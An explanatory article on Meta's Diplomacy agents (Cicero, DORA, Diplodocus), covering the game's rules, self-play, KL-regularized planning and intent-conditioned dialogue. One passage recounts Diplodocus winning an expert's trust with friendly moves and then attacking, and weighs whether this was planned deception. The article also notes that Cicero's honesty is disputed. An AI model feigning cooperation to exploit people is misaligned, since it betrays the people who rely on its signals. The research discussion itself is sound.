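# Cicero and the training of AI agents to negotiate: language, planning, honesty and theory of mind in the game of Diplomacy

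## The game of Diplomacy and what Cicero was built to do

Cicero is an artificial intelligence (AI) agent, a program that picks its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers at Meta built it to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reported that Cicero scored more than double the average of the people it played over 40 games in an online league.

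Computers had already beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker, but none of those games requires conversation. To do well at Diplomacy, a program has to write to strangers in ordinary English, work out what they are likely to do, and get some of them to help it. That made Cicero a test case for training machines to negotiate. People argue over it because an agent that can persuade people might also mislead them, and because a high score does not show whether the agent understands them.

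### The rules

Allan Calhamer, the American who invented Diplomacy, finished its design in 1954. Each player takes one of the Great Powers of Europe in the years before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain a supply centre. A power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls, so when it takes a centre from a neighbour, it usually gains a piece and the neighbour loses one. Russia starts with four centres and the other powers with three each, which leaves 12 unowned. Once those are taken, a player can gain centres only by taking them from other players. The first player to hold 18 centres, a bare majority, wins outright.

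Each turn begins with negotiation. Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) allows half an hour for this on the first turn and 15 minutes on each later one; the league that Cicero entered allowed five minutes. Players go off in twos and threes and may say anything they like. They can propose a joint attack, pass on what somebody else told them, threaten, or lie. No promise is binding, even a written one. Each player then secretly writes an order for every unit, and everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also convoy an army across water. The game has no dice, and the only luck is in the draw for countries at the start.

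Every unit has the same strength, which is much of the reason players need allies. If one army attacks another and neither has support, the strengths are equal and the defender stays put. To dislodge it, the attacker needs support from a second unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. Calhamer (1975), in *Introduction to Diplomacy*, gives the example of an army in Brest that moves to Picardy with support from a fleet in the English Channel. The attack has strength two, so a single unit in Picardy, with strength one, must retreat. If the defender also had a supporter, the strengths would be two against two and neither army would move.

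The supporting unit can belong to another player. Suppose the army in Brest is French and the fleet in the Channel is English. France cannot take Picardy with that army alone, so the French player has to persuade the English player to use the fleet's turn to support the attack, presumably by offering something in return. When the orders are revealed, the fleet may turn out to have moved elsewhere, in which case the attack fails.

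Players move at the same time, so they have to guess what their opponents will do. In another of Calhamer's examples, Italy owns Naples and Tunis but has only one fleet nearby, and a Turkish fleet threatens both. If the two fleets head for the same centre, they block each other and Italy loses nothing, but if they head for different ones, Turkey gains a centre. Whichever centre Italy chooses to defend, Turkey can take the other if it predicts that choice. Gray, Lerer and colleagues point out in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) that the best way to play may have to include some randomness.

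Lying is legal, but Renegade Game Studios' *Diplomacy Quick Start Rules* (2023) warns that a player who lies consistently will run out of willing allies. Calhamer advised players to betray others, which players call stabbing, "when necessary, but not frivolously", and only with enough force to prevent retaliation. He also thought hard bargains were a waste of time because the other player would not keep them.

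Players call the negotiation "press". Full-press Diplomacy allows free private conversation, while in no-press Diplomacy, also known as gunboat, players may only submit moves. They can still communicate through those moves, for instance by supporting a neighbour's unit unasked to propose an alliance. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero. Zijlstra was playing Austria in a no-press game in which Diplodocus, another of Meta's agents, played Italy. Diplodocus entered an Austrian home centre early on, then made amends with a series of friendly support orders that had no tactical use. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left a few places open, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

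### Scoring and mixed motives

Many games end without a winner. The rulebook divides a draw equally among the survivors, but the research on Cicero and its immediate predecessors mostly uses sum-of-squares scoring, which rewards the size of a player's holdings. If player *i* ends with *C*ᵢ centres, that player's share is

*C*ᵢ² ÷ (*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … + *C*₇²).

If three players survive with 17, 10 and 7 centres, the squares are 289, 100 and 49, which add up to 438, so their shares are about 66%, 23% and 11%. An equal split would have given each of them a third. A player who reaches 18 centres gets 100% and the others get nothing. In Cicero's league, according to the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), games without a winner stopped at the end of the game year 1908. The seven shares always add up to 100%, so an average player scores one seventh, or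 about 14.3%, which is the baseline for any agent's score.

Because the total is fixed, Diplomacy is a zero-sum game across all seven players, but two of them can both gain at the others' expense. Here are two other ways the same board might have gone.

| Centres at the end | Leader's share | Second player's share | Third player's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 10, 7 | 66.0% | 22.8% | 11.2% |
| 17, 9, 8 | 66.6% | 18.7% | 14.7% |
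| 18, 10, 6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the leader gains one more centre, the other two players score zero, so they have a strong reason to defend each other. But the third player could gain about three and a half points by taking a centre from the second, the only ally available against the leader.

Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game, meaning that players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) place such games between those of pure common interest and those of pure conflict. They argue that pure conflict is rare and hardly occurs outside two-player games, since a third player usually gives some pair a reason to join forces. AI research had nonetheless leaned towards conflict. By their rough count, 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent work were to studies of conflicting interests, compared with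 2% for economics papers. In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, players must work out who secretly belongs to the other side. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) notes that these games assign teams beforehand, whereas alliances in Diplomacy form and dissolve during play.

All this makes theory of mind important. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict and explain what they do. It includes recognizing that others may believe or want different things from oneself, as when an ally does not yet know that an attack is coming.

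### How a program learns a game

A policy assigns a probability to each action a player might take in a given situation. In the Naples example, a policy for the Italian fleet might be to sail to Naples half the time and to Tunis the other half. A value function is a learned estimate of the final score a player can expect from a given position. With a value function, a program can look a turn or two ahead and estimate how good the resulting position is, without playing every line out to the end.

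One way to get a policy is imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning. A program goes through records of human games and adjusts its policy until it gives high probability to the moves people made. This procedure does not train the policy to win. The resulting policy tends to play like the people it imitates, and often somewhat worse.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error instead. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its policy towards whatever brought more of it. In self-play, the other players are copies of the program. This has strong theoretical backing for two-player games in which the players' interests are strictly opposed. Given enough computing power, certain self-play methods arrive at a policy that no opponent can beat on average, provided the game is balanced. This holds however the opponent thinks, and even if the program has never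 seen a human move.

That guarantee no longer holds when a game involves cooperation. There may be countless workable conventions for acting together, and copies of one program can settle on any of them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give language as the clearest example in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Agents that learned to communicate only with their own copies would almost certainly not arrive at English, so they would be useless as partners to an English speaker. More computing power would not help, because the only problem with their private language is that no human uses it.

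### From hand-written players to neural networks

Most of the famous successes of game-playing AI came in the more favourable case, two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the poker program Libratus beat leading professionals in 2017. Conversation has no value in such games because neither player has a reason to believe what the other says. Poker involves bluffing, but players bluff through their bets and don't need anyone's agreement.

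Work on Diplomacy is older than either program. According to Danny Loeb, the publisher Avalon Hill sold a computer version in 1982 that refereed games but barely played them. Researchers at the Hebrew University then wrote a program that could negotiate. Kraus and Lehmann's *Diplomat, an Agent in a Multi Agent Environment* (1988) describes how it made and answered proposals, judged relations among the other players, and relied on rules of thumb specific to the game. Their later paper, *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995), reports that Diplomat consistently played better than people. If so, its success was hard to repeat. De Jonge and colleagues organised contests for negotiating Diplomacy programs in 2017 and 2018, and in *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* (2018) they found that no entry gained significantly from negotiating. Such hand-written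 agents typically exchanged structured offers, such as a peace treaty or a specific order, rather than free English.

Even in no-press Diplomacy, where players cannot talk, the number of possible moves is enormous. A unit has on average 26 possible orders, so a player with ten units has about 140 trillion combinations to choose from each turn, while six other players are choosing theirs. Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large numbers of examples, offered a way to narrow these down to the moves a person might plausibly make. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, assembled 156,468 human games and trained a network called DipNet to imitate the moves in them. It beat the established hand-written bots. A year later Gray and colleagues added a search step, in which the program looks for a better move than the one it would make by imitation. Their agent averaged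 a score of 26.6% in 116 anonymous no-press games and ranked 17th of 901 players on a popular website.

Self-play had mixed results, as the theory would suggest. In 2021 Meta researchers trained an agent called DORA from scratch, with no human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but did poorly in the full game against players unlike itself. Diplodocus, the agent that stabbed Zijlstra, was built to fix this. It also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for departing from how humans play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of it had the highest average scores among everyone who played more than two games. By 2022, then, agents could play the no-press game well, and the main remaining problem was negotiation.

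Later work starts with language models and applies them to the game. *DipLLM* (2025) adapts one to no-press play and still uses Cicero as its state-of-the-art baseline. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) has general-purpose models play full-press games without special training.

### The parts of Cicero

Cicero combines a planner, a dialogue model and a set of filters that screen messages before they reach other players. The planner predicts the other players' likely moves from the board and the conversations so far, then chooses strong moves in response. It also gives the dialogue model what Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues call an intent, a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to. The dialogue model turns the intent into a message. If the plan is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, the message might read "Could you support me into BUL in return?"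 The filters reject messages that are nonsense, contradict the intent, or would reveal something damaging to Cicero. Cicero recomputes its intents whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version of its own moves. The team wanted Cicero to be largely honest with the player it was addressing, but whether they succeeded is disputed.

Cicero's dialogue model and planner learned in very different ways. The dialogue model began as a general language model trained on internet text. Meta then trained it on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 online games to predict what a human player would write next. Cicero learned to write like Diplomacy players, but it never learned by trial and error what to say, because its training did not reward messages for winning games. The planner's policy and value function came from self-play, with a penalty for moving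 too far from an anchor policy, which is a policy learned by imitating human games. The copies of the agent exchanged no messages during self-play because simulating the conversations would have taken far too much computation. In a real game, the planner does take dialogue into account, using another model that learned from human games to predict moves from the board and the dialogue together.

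## Training a planner that stays close to human play

Meta's experience with DORA, an agent trained through self-play, led to the penalty that kept Cicero's planner close to human play. DORA excelled at Diplomacy with two players but did poorly with seven. Self-play that converges to an equilibrium guarantees a strategy that won't lose on average in a two-player zero-sum game, but this guarantee doesn't extend to seven players.

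### Why self-play works for two players

In the Naples example, Italy has one fleet to guard two centres, and Turkey has one fleet to attack them. Suppose Turkey gains one point and Italy loses one whenever Turkey takes a centre. If Italy always guards Naples, a Turkish player who notices will take Tunis every time. If Italy chooses at random with equal odds, Turkey gains half a point on average whatever it does, and no other Italian policy can guarantee Italy a better result. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, each player has a policy of this kind, which gives the best average result the player can guarantee against any opponent. In a balanced game, a player who follows such a policy will not lose on average.

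A program can find such a policy by playing against itself and reducing its regret. Regret is the extra reward per turn that a player would have earned by choosing the single best action every time. Several simple learning rules push regret towards zero.

Suppose two copies, one playing Italy and the other Turkey, play until each has a regret of at most 0.01. Take each one's average policy, meaning its mix of actions over the whole run. Against the other's average policy, no action would earn either country more than 0.01 above what it has been getting. Because one player's gains are the other's losses, each average policy is within 0.02 of the best possible guarantee. This gap shrinks towards zero with more play.

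This works even if the program and its opponent agree on nothing. A game may have several unbeatable policies, but each gives the same guarantee against every opponent, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds.

### Why allies break the guarantee

Suppose France and England want to take a province together. France can move in while England supports the attack, or England can move in while France supports it. Both plans work, and each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing orders alone. But if both players move in, they block each other, and if both give support, nobody attacks. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that an order and its support must match exactly, so an agent that has learned one plan does badly among players who have learned the other.

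The argument about regret fails here too, because it relied on one player's gains being the other's losses. With seven players, an equilibrium only protects a player against one opponent changing policy while everyone else keeps theirs, so it guarantees nothing when the other six are people with their own conventions.

Self-play from scratch also produced a superhuman agent for six-player poker, so the number of players is probably not the problem in itself. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* that self-play may have worked in poker because the game offers few opportunities to cooperate.

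### DORA's results

DORA uses two neural networks, a value network that rates positions and a proposal network that suggests moves. On each turn of a self-play game, it considers up to 50 proposed moves for each player and rates the positions they lead to. It then runs a regret-reducing procedure to find an approximate equilibrium among those moves. Training shifts the proposal network towards the moves in that equilibrium and the value network towards the equilibrium's value.

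Both networks start out random, so the hard part is finding good moves at all. In one position from the DORA paper, Austria has only two moves that would dislodge a French unit, and random selection would find one about once in a million tries. DORA therefore also tests variations on moves it already rates highly, changing the orders of neighbouring units together.

The two-player version pits France against Austria on the usual map. The researchers invited top players of this variant and let them practise against DORA as much as they liked before the official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, which most players consider the harder side. Its average over both sides was 78% after the researchers adjusted for luck in its own random choices. However, a program that the team trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of its games against it.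 The theoretical guarantee assumes that the program considers every action and visits every position repeatedly, but DORA could only sample them.

In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of an agent among six copies of another, so the baseline is again one-seventh, or 14.3%. Gray and colleagues built the agent SearchBot from human games.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single agent |
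|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot could hardly survive among copies of DORA, yet a lone DORA did worse than average among copies of SearchBot. When DORA was trained again with the same method but a different random seed, a lone copy of either version did very badly among copies of the other. A likelier explanation than weakness is that each run settled on its own way of cooperating, since a weak agent should still have done about as well as equally weak opponents.

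DORA did no better with people, scoring 13% over 50 games in a tournament that Meta ran in 2022. An expert who reviewed some of those games without knowing which agent had played them thought DORA tried to cooperate but misjudged what humans would do. The expert cited a game in which DORA, as Turkey, repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack, and said DORA failed to "account for vindictiveness over always playing best". DORA had trained by playing copies of itself, which do not play vindictively, so it had no experience of such play.

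Starting self-play from networks trained on human games is an obvious remedy, and it helps, but ordinary self-play does not keep the policy close to human play. The DORA team's best version of this approach scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six copies of DORA, and its play had moved away from that of humans. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that this version predicted 37.8% of people's orders, compared with 29.1% for DORA.

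### How piKL works

A program trained only to imitate people can play worse than they do. Jacob and colleagues describe the chess program Maia, whose strongest version learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 but played clearly below their level in most games. People plan ahead, and a program that only copies their moves learns the results of that planning without learning to plan.

piKL, the planning method that Jacob and colleagues introduced, starts from an imitation policy and improves it by search. That policy serves as the anchor, written τ. Each player *i* is assumed to choose a policy π that maximises

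*U*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × *D*(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here *u*ᵢ is the player's expected score, π₋ᵢ is the other players' policies, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved from the anchor. The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty.

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of π(*a*)/τ(*a*) over all actions *a*, weighted by how often the policy plays each one. It measures how much more the policy's moves would surprise, on average, an observer who expects everyone to follow the anchor policy than one who knows the true policy. It is zero if the two policies are the same, and it is large when the policy relies on moves people rarely make. A policy that always plays a move people choose one time in five has a divergence of about 1.6. If people choose the move one time in a thousand, the divergence is about 6.9.

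The policy that strikes the best balance has a simple form. If *Q*(*a*) is the expected score from action *a*, then

π(*a*) is proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

So an action's probability depends on how often people play it, multiplied by a factor that grows with its value. Suppose that in some position people defend 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and that defending is worth 0.3 and attacking 0.5. With λ at 0.1, defending gets a weight of 0.8 × e³, or about 16.1, and attacking gets 0.2 × e⁵, or about 29.7. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.35 and 0.65. Other choices of λ give very different policies:

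| λ | Probability of defending | Probability of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (pure imitation) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | less than 0.00000001 | almost 1 |

The formula for *U* shows why a mixture does best when λ is 0.1. Copying people exactly earns 0.34 on average with no penalty. Always attacking earns 0.5 with a penalty of 0.16, leaving about 0.34. The 0.35/0.65 mixture earns 0.43 with a penalty of 0.05, leaving about 0.38.

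λ can also be read as the advantage in value that multiplies the odds of choosing an action by e, or about 2.7. In the example, attacking is better by 0.2, which is twice λ, so the odds of attacking rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, from 4 to 1 against to nearly 2 to 1 in favour.

So far the values have been fixed, but in Diplomacy the value of an action depends on what the others do at the same time. piKL deals with this by repetition. On each iteration it works out the value of every action against the other players' current policies, then uses the formula above to get a new policy for each player. It doesn't replace the old policies outright. On iteration *t*, the updated policy is

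πₜ = ((*t* − 1)/*t*) × πₜ₋₁ + (1/*t*) × (the new policy from the formula).

On the fourth iteration, for instance, the new policy counts for a quarter and the average of the earlier ones for three quarters. Without averaging, the players in the Naples example could keep changing their moves forever, with Turkey switching to whichever centre Italy had just left and Italy following. The averages settle even if the successive responses keep changing. Cicero runs 256 iterations when it predicts another player's moves.

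Jacob and colleagues proved that the final policy's divergence from the anchor is at most about *D*ᵢ/λ, where *D*ᵢ is an upper limit on the rewards in the game. For two-player zero-sum games, they also proved that the result is close to an equilibrium of the original game, with a maximum error that shrinks as λ decreases. Neither theorem guarantees a good score in a game with six humans, so the evidence for piKL in Diplomacy is experimental.

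The researchers tested piKL on 226 no-press games that the imitation policy had not seen, and in 700 games for each setting against six copies of that policy. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it outscored search with no penalty by about 5% and was about 6% more accurate. Search with no penalty did worse because it mispredicts what human-like opponents will do, and the best reply to a wrong prediction is often a bad move.

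### Allowing for different kinds of player

Using a single λ assumes that all players are equally strong. An extension, distributional lambda piKL (DiL-piKL), instead draws a new λ for each player on every iteration. The higher the λ, the more the modeled player follows habit rather than calculating.

This matters most when a habitual move is a serious blunder. Suppose that in the earlier position, where people defend 80% of the time, defending is now worth 0 and attacking is worth 1. With λ fixed at 0.1, piKL predicts that a player will defend about once in 5,500 games. If half the players have a λ of 1 and half have a λ of 0.01, it predicts that players will defend about 30% of the time. Some people do blunder that badly, and a planner that rules it out will miss chances and misjudge its allies.

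The agent can also use one range of λ to predict other players and a lower λ for its own moves. For Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues drew every player's λ from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1 while computing the equilibrium, then chose the agent's actual move with 0.0001. The other players can't tell in advance which λ an opponent has, so their predicted moves allow for all four values. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) also uses a range of λ to represent people of varying skill. It keeps the same human anchor throughout so that repeated improvement does not move the policy away from human conventions.

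### Diplodocus against human players

To train Diplodocus, the researchers started DORA's training loop from networks trained on human games and replaced its equilibrium search with DiL-piKL. They trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. Diplodocus-High's self-play therefore stayed closer to the anchor.

The researchers then ran the 200-game tournament in which DORA had done badly. Four agents played 50 games each, with one agent and six people in every game. Everyone was anonymous, and the people knew that one of the seven players was a program but not which. Meta recruited them through Diplomacy mailing lists and a website for the game, and paid them by the hour to give them less reason to collude. To keep each game to a few hours, the researchers limited turns to five minutes and had games end at a random point from the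 game year 1909 onwards. The contractor who ran the games ended many of the first 80 or so too early.

The fourth agent, BRBot, learned by self-play to exploit the imitation policy. The ranking below covers the 43 participants with at least five games and adjusts for the strength of their opponents and the countries they played.

| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
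| Highest-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The margins are standard errors, and they are wide. The tournament shows that Diplodocus played at the level of the experts in this group and much better than DORA, but not that it was better than the best humans or even BRBot. Games among programs provide more evidence for the comparison with BRBot. In those games, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28% against a mixed group of agents, while BRBot scored 18%.

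Three experts also reviewed games from all four agents without knowing which was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as their preferred ally. But one called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak, probably in part because each expert saw a different set of seven games per agent.

Diplodocus still found strategies that people avoid, despite the anchor. Zijlstra recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that it tended to play Germany as a naval power, which left its border with France weak. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because a Germany full of fleets did not look like a threat to them. As England, it once abandoned its whole homeland, then retook it and finished in a very strong position.

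Diplodocus showed how much an agent can communicate without words when, playing Italy, it befriended Zijlstra's Austria and then attacked. Besides issuing friendly support orders, it built two fleets, which Zijlstra took as a sign that it wanted to work together.

The betrayal can be explained without a plan to deceive. Diplodocus looks one turn ahead and recomputes its policy every turn, so friendly orders may have had the highest value while Austria was well defended, and an attack once it wasn't. One of the experts noticed that Diplodocus-Low also seemed to reassess its alliances every turn. A plan to deceive is still possible, though, because the value function estimates the final score, and self-play could have trained it to rate positions with a trusting neighbour more highly. One remembered game isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The effect on Zijlstra was the same either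 way, and nothing in the training reward discouraged the betrayal.

### Signs of a badly chosen λ

If λ is too low, the agent becomes incompatible with human allies. It predicts few of their moves, supports attacks that nobody makes, and fails to allow for retaliation. These problems can be hidden when the agent plays against copies of itself, because the copies share the same conventions. DORA, which in effect had a λ of zero, looked unbeatable when six copies of it faced one outsider. Putting a single copy among human-like players exposes the problems.

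If λ is too high, the agent copies human errors as well as conventions. It predicts people's moves well but scores little better than an imitation policy, and it misses threats that a one-turn search would reveal. In a mixed group of eight agents, Jacob and colleagues' imitation policy scored 7.9%, while piKL with λ at 0.001 scored 32.9%.

A researcher therefore has to measure both accuracy and score. In the experiments on Diplomacy, a planner with a λ of 0.1 was about as accurate as pure imitation but scored 1.4 times as much.

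A designer can also choose a sensible λ for the agent but a bad one for the other players. BRBot trained with no penalty on its own play while the other six players followed the imitation policy exactly. It learned to punish blunders that people make less often than that policy does. One expert thought it did best when its neighbours made severe mistakes. Another noticed that it sent friendly signals to every other power at once, which made the signals uninformative.

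No single λ suits every position either. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022, supplement) multiplied λ by ten on the first turn so that Cicero would play, and expect, the variety of openings that people use. They also raised it in positions where the outcome was very uncertain, because people seemed to pay less attention to small differences in value there.

### How Cicero's training accounted for talk

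Diplodocus played Diplomacy without conversation, but Cicero's value function had to estimate scores in a game where any two players might be privately arranging a joint attack. Self-play included no conversations, so the team learned from the moves that human conversations had led to.

Suppose France wants to move into either Ruhr or Munich, and Germany is willing to support it. In human games, the two players would usually agree on a province by message. The records might then look like this, with invented numbers:

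| | Germany supports the move to Ruhr | Germany supports the move to Munich |
|---|---|---|
| France moves to Ruhr | 45% | 5% |
| France moves to Munich | 5% | 45% |

Each player chooses each province half the time. A planner with a separate anchor for each player would therefore predict that their orders match only half the time, and would treat alliances as unreliable. In the full table, the orders match in 90% of games. The table omits the players' messages but still captures the coordination those messages produced.

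Cicero's team built this into a version of piKL called CoShar piKL, for "correlated and shared". It has one anchor policy for all seven players, which gives a probability to each complete set of orders. If **a** is such a set, and *a*ᵢ is player *i*'s part of it, the update becomes

π(**a**) is proportional to τ(**a**) × exp((*Q*₁(*a*₁) + … + *Q*₇(*a*₇))/λ).

If all the actions are equally valuable, this reproduces the table. If Ruhr becomes more valuable to France, both entries in the top row grow, but a French move there is still nine times as likely to have German support as not. The copies in self-play thus coordinate about as well as people who have talked, without exchanging messages. If the players' choices in the anchor are independent, CoShar piKL reduces to ordinary piKL.

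The full calculation is too large for Diplomacy, where 35 possible actions for each of seven players produce more than 60 billion combinations. The team approximated it by sampling actions for each player separately and then giving more weight to combinations that people tend to play together. In the example, independent choices would produce each combination 25% of the time, so a matching pair would get a weight of 45/25, or 1.8, and a mismatched pair 5/25, or 0.2.

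Training then ran as a loop:

1. The program starts a self-play game with the current policy and value networks, which initially come from human games.
2. On each turn it estimates the value of the players' actions, applies the update with λ at 0.03, and samples sets of orders from the result.
3. It looks one turn ahead and averages the value network's estimates for the positions that those orders lead to.
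4. It stores the position, the improved policy and the average value, then plays one of the sampled sets of orders and moves on to the next turn.
5. Meanwhile, other machines train the policy network to match the stored policies and the value network to match the stored values, and send the updated networks back to the games.

If the value network rates a position at 0.30 for France, for example, and rates the positions one turn later at 0.34 on average, training moves the first estimate towards 0.34. Over many games, these updates carry information about final scores back to earlier and earlier positions, while the anchor stays fixed.

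Training the value function on human results alone would have given the team only about 100,000 final outcomes, and a game's outcome is weak evidence of what any one position in it was worth. Self-play can generate as many games as the computers can run. It also values positions as if play will continue in a human style but with fewer blunders. Bakhtin and colleagues had noted in the Diplodocus paper that this matters for positions such as stalemate lines, where a defence holds only if the players get every order right.

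To test whether the joint anchor made a difference, the team compared value functions in games among programs. Against agents that coordinated their moves, the value function trained with the joint anchor did significantly better than the rest, while one trained by Diplodocus's method barely improved on imitation. Among agents that chose their moves independently, Diplodocus's method did better. This is the expected result if the joint anchor captures coordination, since it overestimates alliances among players who can't arrange them. The team didn't repeat the comparison with human players.

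The joint anchor captures the average effect of talk between people in similar positions. It can indicate that France and Germany will probably coordinate, but not which message would persuade Germany or whether a clumsy one would alienate it. In a live game, Cicero replaces this anchor with one that also depends on the conversation so far.

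## Training a language model to speak for a plan

A model that only imitates human conversations can write plausible messages that may have nothing to do with the moves Cicero's planner has chosen. The team therefore trained the dialogue model to take a plan as part of its input and write messages that fit it.

### The data and the model

The 40,408 games with dialogue came from a larger set of 125,261 that people had played on webDiplomacy.net. Before handing over the records, the site removed players' identities and ran software to delete personal information. The team set aside 20,563 of the 12,901,662 messages to check the model and trained it on the rest.

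The dialogue model started out as R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. R2C2 had learned by reconstructing damaged passages of internet text. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If *x* is everything the model reads and *y* is the message a person actually sent, training on the Diplomacy messages raises

log *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σₖ log *p*(*y*ₖ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁),

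where *y*ₖ is the message's *k*th token. In other words, it makes each token of the real message more probable, given the input and the tokens before it.

The input is a text of up to 2,048 tokens. Besides the plan, it contains:

- the sender's conversations with all six other players;
- recent orders, and the current position of every unit and supply centre;
- any votes for a draw;
- the game's settings, such as turn length and scoring system;
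- the current turn and the time since the last message;
- the sender's rating, from 1 to 5.

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* gives a made-up training example in which Turkey writes to Austria. The plan is for a Turkish fleet to move from the Aegean to the Ionian Sea with support from an Austrian fleet in Greece. The model must learn to predict Turkey's message, which begins "i want you to support me into the ION".

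In Cicero's own games, the team always used a rating of 5, which marks roughly the top fifth of players, so that the model would imitate better players. The opening message of a game was a particular problem because no earlier conversation set the style, so the team inserted two messages by expert players into the history, as if Cicero had already sent them to other countries. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, people preferred the ones written with these examples 73% of the time.

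### The limits of imitation

Bakhtin and colleagues argue that ordinary training would teach the model to imitate the messages in its data but not to outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this claim in *Transcendence*. If several people contribute equally to the data and a model reproduces their mix of answers exactly, its average reward is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. For example, if three players' messages earn 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the model earns 0.2. Asking for a rating of 5 gives the model better players to imitate, but the same limit applies within that group.

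A model can get past this limit by choosing the most common answer instead of reproducing the mix of answers in its data. Suppose three players each choose between two moves and each gets 60% of positions right, with independent mistakes. A model that copies their mix of moves is right 60% of the time, while one that follows the majority is right 65% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tested this in chess by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output. Models trained on games by players rated no higher than 1000 or 1300 reached about 1500. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass that level, which the researchers linked to a lack of diversity in its data.

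*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways a model trained to imitate people can outperform them. It can draw on different people for different subjects, provided they write more about what they know well, or it can combine facts that no single person knew all of.

Cicero's dialogue model favoured likely wording because it sampled each token from the smallest set of options that together held 90% of the probability. This removes some unusual mistakes, but it doesn't make the model search for the best plan. If most players in some position propose a weak alliance, a model that favours common messages will propose it too.

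### What an intent is

Cicero's team got around this by separating what a message proposes from how it is worded. If *z* stands for a plan, the probability that a person writes message *y* in situation *x* is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) × *P*(*z* | *x*),

with the sum running over all plans. The factor *P*(*z* | *x*) is how often people pursue each plan, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is how they write when they do. An imitation model copies both. Cicero takes only the wording from people and has its planner choose *z*. If 80% of players in a position would ask for help against Russia and 20% for help against Turkey, an imitation model asks for the same things in the same proportions. When Cicero's planner prefers Turkey, the dialogue model writes the sort of message that the 20% would have sent.

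The team defined a message's intent, the plan *z*, as the most likely set of actions that its sender and recipient will take if they exchange no further messages. The intent covers the current turn and later ones, up to and including the next turn on which units move. The intent of "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" would include an order for the army in Munich to go to Burgundy.

The team considered richer intents that could have told the language model which planned moves to discuss, included third parties' moves, or asked for a particular tone. They left these out because richer intents are harder to label in old messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to take the language model outside the range of its training data. To control tone, for example, the team would have needed a tone label for each of nearly 13 million messages. The planner can evaluate only moves, so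 it would also have needed a way to decide whether a threat was worth more than an apology. And some combinations of tone and plan might be so rare in human games that the model would have few examples to imitate.

Restricting intents to moves leaves out much of the conversation. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, annotated 8,878 utterances from another collection of Diplomacy games and found no intended move in 4,412 of them, including "Lemme think about your idea".

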